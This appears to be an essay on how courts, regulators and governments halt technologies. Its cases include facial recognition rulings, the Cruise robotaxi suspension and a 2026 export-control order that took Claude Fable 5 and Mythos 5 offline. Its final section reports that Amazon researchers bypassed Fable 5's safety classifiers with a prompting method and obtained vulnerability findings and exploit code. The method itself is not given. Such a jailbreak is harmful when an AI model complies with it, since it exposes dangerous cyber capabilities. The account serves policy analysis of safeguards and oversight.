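A declaration is a court's formal statement of what the law is or whether someone has broken it. Unlike an injunction, it doesn't order anyone to stop, so a police force can ignore it without automatically being in contempt of court, but British public bodies nearly always change what they do after losing.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal declared in August 2020 that the force's use of live facial recognition had been unlawful. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had sued after passing police cameras in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. The court found that the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had assessed the privacy risks badly and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not consider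 the scanning itself disproportionate.

South Wales Police stopped live scanning, then resumed it under new policies. The declaration served as a list of problems to fix, much as the Arkansas ruling did for home care. Police could fix most of them by writing clearer rules, while still scanning everyone who walked past.

London's Metropolitan Police adopted its current facial recognition policy in September 2024. The High Court upheld it on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. Thompson, a Black community worker, had sued after an incident near London Bridge in February 2024, when the system matched him to a watchlist photo of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

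The policy allows live scanning to protect major events and important sites. It also allows scanning in crime hotspots, in places where missing people are likely to be, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. It sets out who can go on a watchlist. Before each operation, officers must weigh its benefits against its effects on people's rights, including the risk of discouraging lawful protest. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match the watchlist. The judges concluded that these rules left no room for arbitrary decisions and corrected the faults found in *Bridges*.

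The ruling is only a limited endorsement of facial recognition. The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, and did not claim that the scanning was disproportionate or that the force had neglected its equality duty. The High Court of Justice refused to admit expert reports on how effective the system was and how much of London it could cover. It reviewed only the September 2024 policy, which did not yet exist when officers stopped Thompson. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also argues that the narrow challenge left important questions open.

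London police can keep using live facial recognition cameras, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

*Bridges* took almost two years from lawsuit to declaration, compared with 19 days for the São Paulo injunction. But *Bridges* had a more lasting effect, because the judges had heard the whole case and explained what was wrong. An interim injunction is better at preventing harm while a case is pending, provided it survives an appeal. A declaration depends on the defendant's respect for the court, so it would be of little use against a company that denies the court's authority.

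### A gym operator, a pharmacy chain and an airport

In February 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure and several related trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check when staff arrived at work. The order covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs would do, and that staff had no real choice. The employers had three months to stop and to delete any data they had no legal duty to keep.

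Serco said it would comply. It also said that it had introduced the technology almost five years earlier and that the ICO had known about it for some years, so the order was hardly an emergency measure. But it influenced other employers. In April 2024 The Guardian reported that other leisure companies, including Virgin Active, were removing or reviewing similar systems. They could change quickly because a cheap substitute was available.

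The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted even later against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, the system raised more than 900 alarms for a single person in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles.

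Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security and had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them. It had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The ban could prevent Rite Aid from bringing it back and serve as a warning to other retailers, but it could not help the customers staff had wrongly accused. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

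The case of Milan's Linate airport is the closest of the three to an emergency halt. Since May 2024, passengers there had been able to register their faces and then board without showing documents. In September 2025 the Garante imposed a provisional limitation, and the airport suspended the service.

The Garante objected to where the airport stored the templates. In May 2024 the EDPB had advised that passengers should keep their own template, for example on their phone, or at least hold the only key to it. Linate kept the templates centrally, outside the passengers' control, so one break-in could have exposed many people's facial data, and people cannot change their faces as they would a password. The airport could fix this by redesigning the storage, and in the meantime passengers could show their documents again. That makes the halt easier to defend than the one against ChatGPT, which left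 users without the service.

### Clearview AI

Clearview copied billions of photos from websites and social media without asking the people in them, so anyone with a photo online could be in its database. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software finds other pictures of the same face, with links to where they appeared. Police usually use it after a crime, not to scan a live crowd.

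In 2022, regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting the data of people in their countries and to delete what it had. The French regulator had first issued the order in November 2021, and added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had still not shown that it complied. The Dutch regulator announced a €30.5 million fine in September 2024, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. It also said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

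These fines come to almost €96 million, but by late 2025 there was no public sign that Clearview had paid any of them or carried out the deletion orders. Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. It also says it cannot tell from a photo whether someone lives in France. There is some truth in this, but Clearview created the problem by collecting photos without knowing whose they were.

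Clearview did contest the case in Britain, where the ICO fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO did have authority over Clearview and sent the case back. By then, more than three years after the order, the ICO had not yet secured the deletion of any data.

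Later that month, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A company with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine, but its managers might worry more about being arrested when they travel there.

### Local users and foreign suppliers

| Target | Measure | Speed | Scope | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | Interim suspension, then a final ruling | More than 15 months from the lawsuit | The city's live search for fugitives | Still inactive at the end of 2025 |
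| São Paulo metro | Injunction | 19 days from the lawsuit | Use, but not installation | Began six weeks after the appeal ruling |
| South Wales Police | Declaration | Almost two years from the lawsuit | The force's past use | Stopped, then returned under new rules |
| Serco Leisure | Regulator's order | Almost five years after introduction | Attendance checks at 38 sites | Serco promised to stop |
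| Rite Aid | Settlement with a five-year ban | More than three years after use ended | Facial recognition for security | Had already stopped |
| Linate airport | Provisional limitation | About 16 months after launch | Boarding by face | Suspended; return unclear |
| Clearview | Deletion orders and fines | 2021 to 2024, depending on the country | Data of people in each country | Database kept running |

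An order against a local user is easier to enforce because the authority can check compliance and punish violations. Gallardo knew which buildings held the data and could send police to copy it. Anyone on the platform could see the stickers on ViaQuatro's cameras. Serco's staff would notice if they still had to scan their faces to clock in. A local user also has property, contracts and managers within the court's reach, and usually wants to keep operating there.

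None of this guarantees cooperation. The Buenos Aires government had the judge removed, and the dispute over whether its system was running shows that even a nearby operator can be hard to monitor. But the claimants could obtain official records and argue about them in a local court.

A regulator in Rome cannot enter Clearview's American offices or inspect its servers. Even if Clearview said it had deleted every Italian face from its database, the regulator would have trouble checking. It would also struggle to collect a fine, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. It cannot cut off the supply of photos, which come from public websites, or stop police in other countries from running searches.

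American courts have more power over Clearview. In 2022, the company settled a lawsuit in Illinois, which has a strict biometric privacy law, by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies nationwide. The settlement left most of its police business intact, but Clearview had good reason to comply because a court could punish a breach.

European regulators can also act against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. It also told the police to ensure, as far as possible, that Clearview erased the data they had sent. If Clearview is right that it has no customers left in the EU, action against customers may have achieved more there than the much larger fines against the company.

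But stopping one customer from using Clearview does not remove anyone from its database, and other customers can keep searching it. Amnesty International found that Argentina's national security ministry bought a Clearview licence in 2024 or 2025, while the Buenos Aires system was inactive. The rulings on that system were against the city government, so they did not prevent the national ministry from buying access to a far larger collection of faces.

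## The suspension of Cruise's driverless taxi permits in California

On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) emailed an order that took Cruise's driverless taxis off the state's roads. Cruise was a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors (GM). The DMV did not need to go to court, because nobody may run driverless cars on California's public roads without its permit.

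Cruise had carried passengers in driverless cars since September 2021 and charged for rides since June 2022. It needed approval from two state agencies. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means public use. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service, and it let Cruise expand in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), dated 10 August. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first. Critics of the expansion counted more than 50 cases in which driverless cars had got in the way of firefighters and other emergency crews. The DMV suspended Cruise 75 days after the resolution.

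### The collision and the video

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had walked into a crossing against a red light, then drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on where the impact was and who was involved. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane.

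Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission, is based on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer questions, but not to bring it up themselves.

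| Agency | First briefing on 3 October | What happened | When it got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | 10:30 a.m., online | Connection problems; no mention of the dragging | Within hours |
| California DMV | 11:30 a.m., partly online | Connection problems; no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
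| State utilities commission | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | No mention of the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | 3:30 p.m., online | Officials saw the car move again and asked about it | During the briefing |

The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive, and the firm had not interviewed any regulators. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video to the California Public Utilities Commission during the phone call, but the commission official on the call denied this. A second commission employee declared that Cruise had sent the video only in response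 to a formal request.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. At a meeting on 16 October, officials from the DMV and the highway patrol accused Cruise of misleading them.

### The grounds for the order

The order took effect immediately, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the agency suspended the deployment permit because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV suspended the driverless testing permit because it found an "unreasonable risk to the public" and a need for immediate suspension to protect people on the road.

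The car in the collision was operating under the deployment permit, so the DMV had to explain why it was suspending the testing permit too. The California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and that they should stay off the road until it could decide whether they were safe. Because a permit system requires the company to remove the regulator's doubts, the DMV faced a much lower standard than the one the U.S. Supreme Court set in the Navy sonar case, where claimants had to show that irreparable harm was likely.

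The DMV also treated Cruise's silence as a danger in itself, because an agency that doesn't know what a car did cannot judge whether similar cars are safe. The rule it used covers "any act or omission" that creates an unreasonable risk, so the DMV did not need to prove intent to deceive, and the argument about the video mattered less. Quinn Emanuel itself called that argument beside the point, since Cruise's staff had indisputably never told the DMV about the dragging.

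Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension, and the DMV's own director or a representative would hear the case. These rules protect the public while the facts are in dispute, but give a company little chance of a quick and independent correction if the agency is wrong.

### Getting the permits back

The suspension had no end date. The DMV sent Cruise a list of questions to answer before it would consider restoring the permits. It wanted an analysis of what had caused the dragging, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and new safety procedures and training for encounters with pedestrians. The DMV also asked why Cruise had not shared complete data at first, what the company had changed to ensure it would in future, and what it had given NHTSA.

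These conditions were much harder to meet than those Italy set for ChatGPT, which was back online 17 days after OpenAI received them. Cruise had to convince the DMV that its cars would drive safely and that its staff would be frank about accidents, and the DMV had no deadline to decide.

It was easy to check that Cruise obeyed the suspension. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but anyone in San Francisco could see if a taxi had nobody at the wheel, and police could impound it. Cruise and GM also owned every car, so no other owners could keep the software running.

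### The nationwide pause and the recall

The DMV's order applied only in California, but on 26 October Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas. In an email to NHTSA the next day, Cruise said it had paused to rebuild public trust and that the pause did not follow any new incidents. In its recall report, it said the pause also gave it time to assess the risk from the software.

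Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out whether the same error could happen again. It finished on 23 October, the day before the suspension, so it might have paused the fleet without the order. But the order probably influenced the timing, because Cruise had kept driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after the collision and stopped them two days after the DMV acted.

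NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. On 2 November Cruise filed a recall of the software in 950 vehicles, which NHTSA published five days later. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised cars and promised to install it in the others before they drove again.

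Cruise had a repair for the immediate fault nine days after the suspension, but its permits stayed suspended. The DMV also had questions that a software repair could not resolve, including why Cruise had told it so little.

### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

The fines came later and were small. Cruise first offered the utilities commission $75,000 but ended up paying $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The commission approved the payment on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). In September NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for reports that left out the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.

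Cruise then agreed to pay another $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge as long as the company meets certain terms. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says the charge was providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, about ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, though the law firm had called that finding provisional.

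The three penalties total about $2.1 million. In June 2023, GM's chief executive repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion in revenue by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Losing the permits was a greater threat to that business than the fines were.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In December 2023 the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. It also halted its drives with safety drivers at some point after the recall, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dates their restart to 14 May 2024. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The DMV had still not restored the driverless permits it had suspended nearly 14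 months earlier.

### What the order caused

The order stopped Cruise's driverless cars in California and blocked its plans to expand there. Cruise itself decided to stop operating in other states, and GM decided to end the business. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept growing in the same city under the same two agencies, so California's permit system did not make robotaxis impossible to run.

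Still, the suspension probably contributed to GM's decision to leave. Cruise carried no passengers in driverless cars in its home city for more than a year while Waymo did, and GM gave competition as one of its reasons for leaving. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's leaders for the suspension and called it a "self-inflicted wound". If the leaders had described the dragging to the DMV on 3 October, the agency might only have demanded a repair, though it could still have suspended the permits on safety grounds alone.

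The number of injuries the order prevented is harder to estimate. The circumstances of the dragging were rare enough that Cruise needed weeks of searching and simulation to study them, so the same fault might not have hurt anyone else that winter. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation after Cruise had ceased operations, counted five pedestrian collisions in the company's reports, including three that caused injuries. In all five, the Cruise car had tried to avoid the person. Some passengers presumably switched to human-driven cars, which also carry a risk of hitting people.

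Vogt made a similar point when he phoned the DMV's director on the morning of the suspension and asked whether the state should really suspend a permit over an accident that a human had started. But the DMV's complaint was about what the car did after it had stopped, and what Cruise then left out of its account. The case for the suspension rests mainly on this missing information, because if Cruise withheld details of the worst accident in its history, the DMV had little reason to trust its account of lesser ones.

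### Waymo and the freeways

The DMV used the same kind of power more narrowly against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

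Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Like Cruise, it went further than the order required, pausing freeway driving in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars reliably recognise and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter wrote on 18 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV had given no timeline.

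The DMV acted against Waymo within six days of the first November incident, although nobody was hurt, compared with 22 days for Cruise. It already knew about the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents on 18 May had led to earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo had also paused freeway rides and filed a federal recall, then resumed the rides later in the year. The November incidents suggest that its repairs had not worked well enough, which is a good reason for a regulator to demand test results before lifting a halt. The DMV cited how the cars drove and did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything, which may be why it barred Waymo only from freeways.

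### What a permit depends on

The DMV had several advantages over the European regulators that ordered Clearview to delete people's faces. It had the power to stop the cars before anything went wrong, and companies that test driverless cars in California have to report collisions to it. Cruise also depended on valuable permits that the DMV could suspend without a court's help, while Clearview didn't need a permit to operate in Europe.

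Even so, the DMV might have missed the dragging. It found out because other officials knew. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies had seen the video over a working connection. A permit system that has a single regulator, or that relies only on what the company chooses to mention, could leave a dangerous product in use for much longer. The programmer Dan Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large companies in it would have been. If Luu is right, regulators of other AI products would need their own access to incident records.

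Permits also worked here because the cars were few, easy to see and on Californian streets. Police can't spot or impound software that runs in a distant data centre, which is a problem for any plan to license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A permit also doesn't help if the agency is reluctant to suspend it. The utilities commission had power over Cruise's service too, and less than two months before the collision it had used that power to let the service grow.

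## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The release required no permit that the US government could suspend, so three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send or reveal to foreigners. By that night, no customer anywhere could use either model. This was the first time a government had ended general access to a frontier model, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

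Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with smaller AI systems called classifiers screening requests and answers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that these classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

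### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

All times in this table are US Eastern.

| Date and time (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials that it has bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government phones and, by a company source's account, gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
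| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Much of what is known about 11 and 12 June comes from unnamed people on both sides, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon raised the alarm even though it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials about the model that night and the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

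The 90-minute deadline and the directive were separate demands, though Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* treats them as one. According to the company source, the deadline was given in the 1 p.m. call, so it expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic did not withdraw the models when the deadline passed. The letter carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties, and the models were offline within five hours of its arrival.

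The government issued a binding order less than a day after Amazon's report. The Garante took ten days to act after the ChatGPT breach, and California's DMV took 22 days after the Cruise collision.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic would need an individual licence, "until further notice", before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reason for the restriction, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter how to get the restriction lifted.

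### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

American export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technical plans to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Lutnick's letter also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

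Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, which is how OpenAI could block Italy and keep serving France, but it can't determine their citizenship that way.

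Checking users' passports would have solved only part of the problem. Many people reach a model through their employer's software, which sends requests for the whole workforce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that automated agents and internal tools could also pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone noticing. Anthropic might have managed such checks for a few hundred organisations, but it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

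Lutnick may have wanted a total shutdown. According to a reporter's post copied on the site Backlist, Amodei told him, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". If the report is accurate, the nationality rule was also a way to take the product off the American market, although export law regulates transfers to foreigners, not sales to Americans.

Anthropic was already blocking users in countries the United States regards as adversaries, so most of the users the order cut off were Americans or lived in friendly countries. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the British academics Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. They conclude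 that other states can no longer count on American models for their cyber defence.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

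Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it an odd choice, because the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that typing a question into a chatbot counts as receiving an export.

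*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let someone run their own copy. They fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect some foreign employees and hardly any customers.

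A sufficiently dangerous answer from one of the models might itself count as controlled technology, because export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The letter also named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

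In practice, the order ended access to the running model, which is where the law is weakest. The government has traditionally not applied export controls to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review focuses on the word "release". A deemed export requires someone to release technology to a foreign national inside the United States, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

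The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation a release. Distillation may be easier and more damaging than reverse engineering, so the analogy is imperfect, but the government would probably have had the harder case to argue.

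Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have left Fable 5 running. But few companies would risk prosecution to test that reading, especially not one that had just filed to go public.

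In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by contrast, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group calls the government's case persuasive. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Courts justify interim orders in much the same way, but a judge hears at least some evidence before granting one, and the Garante's president needed his board's approval within a month. Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve Lutnick's letter at any stage.

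### The lawsuit by a customer

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use the model and described it as integral to building and running its platform. That description is surprising because the model had been public for only three days. The company's legal arguments were stronger, including that the order exceeded the export control statute and that a model's answers may be "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

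The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the court to set the order aside and planned to ask for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working with it. It is unclear how the case ended. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to stop. The courts may therefore not decide whether using a chatbot is an export until another company receives such a letter.

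### The disputed evidence

Amazon's researchers had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that eight models, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and the government has not published a different result.

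Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders of computer systems ask every day. A group of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter to Lutnick on 14 June, adding that the ban deprived American defenders of the model.

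Officials were less worried about the particular vulnerabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic can fairly point out that what someone obtained by bypassing its safeguards is freely available elsewhere, but it should still ask whether the same method would give access to something more dangerous.

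Anthropic responded that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a partial failure would expose only harmless material. It says Amazon's technique falls within this safety margin. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock dangerous abilities in all areas. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually.

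The most useful experiment would have been to try Amazon's technique on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe how hard anyone tried to unlock them.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, rather than dismissing the problem as isolated. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

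Anthropic said on the evening of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A day's pause would have done the company little harm compared with what followed, so it probably misjudged the officials. But that is a poor reason for a national security order, because a company can be overconfident about a safeguard that works.

### What the government was trying to control

Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the department had an evaluation on 12 June that reached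 a different conclusion, it has not published it.

Hoefer (2026) describes two possible standards in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is an argument of this kind. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, regardless of what existing tools can do.

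The incremental approach spares companies from restrictions that achieve nothing, but it requires officials to know what every other model can do. The capability-based approach is easier to administer and allows earlier action, which matters because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous.

Anthropic had added a classifier and promised closer cooperation, but the model that returned on 1 July was as capable as it had been before the halt. The end of the halt therefore does not fit a purely capability-based approach. Either the government had been worried about that one technique all along, or it cared more about the company's willingness to respond.

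Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That would help explain why Lutnick relied on a provision about foreign military intelligence and included Mythos 5, which few people could use. The report had a single source, though, and Anthropic says nobody in the government raised the issue.

Another possible explanation is political. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, who was unsure whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He called it "cartoonish" either way, because the administration was willing to sell advanced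 chips to China while denying the models to Britain.

The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. A government can reasonably take such a warning seriously, but the warning was about the model without safeguards, and the dispute in June was about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

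### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This sequence makes sense if the worry was who might use the model, because Anthropic and the government knew who these users were. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*), and he lifted the controls on both models four days later.

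Perez praises this sequence as a structured, evidence-based reopening, which existing rules on stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect. It was better than switching everything back on at once. But the government did not publish the evidence or the standard it applied, so another company could learn little from the case about how to get a halted model back online.

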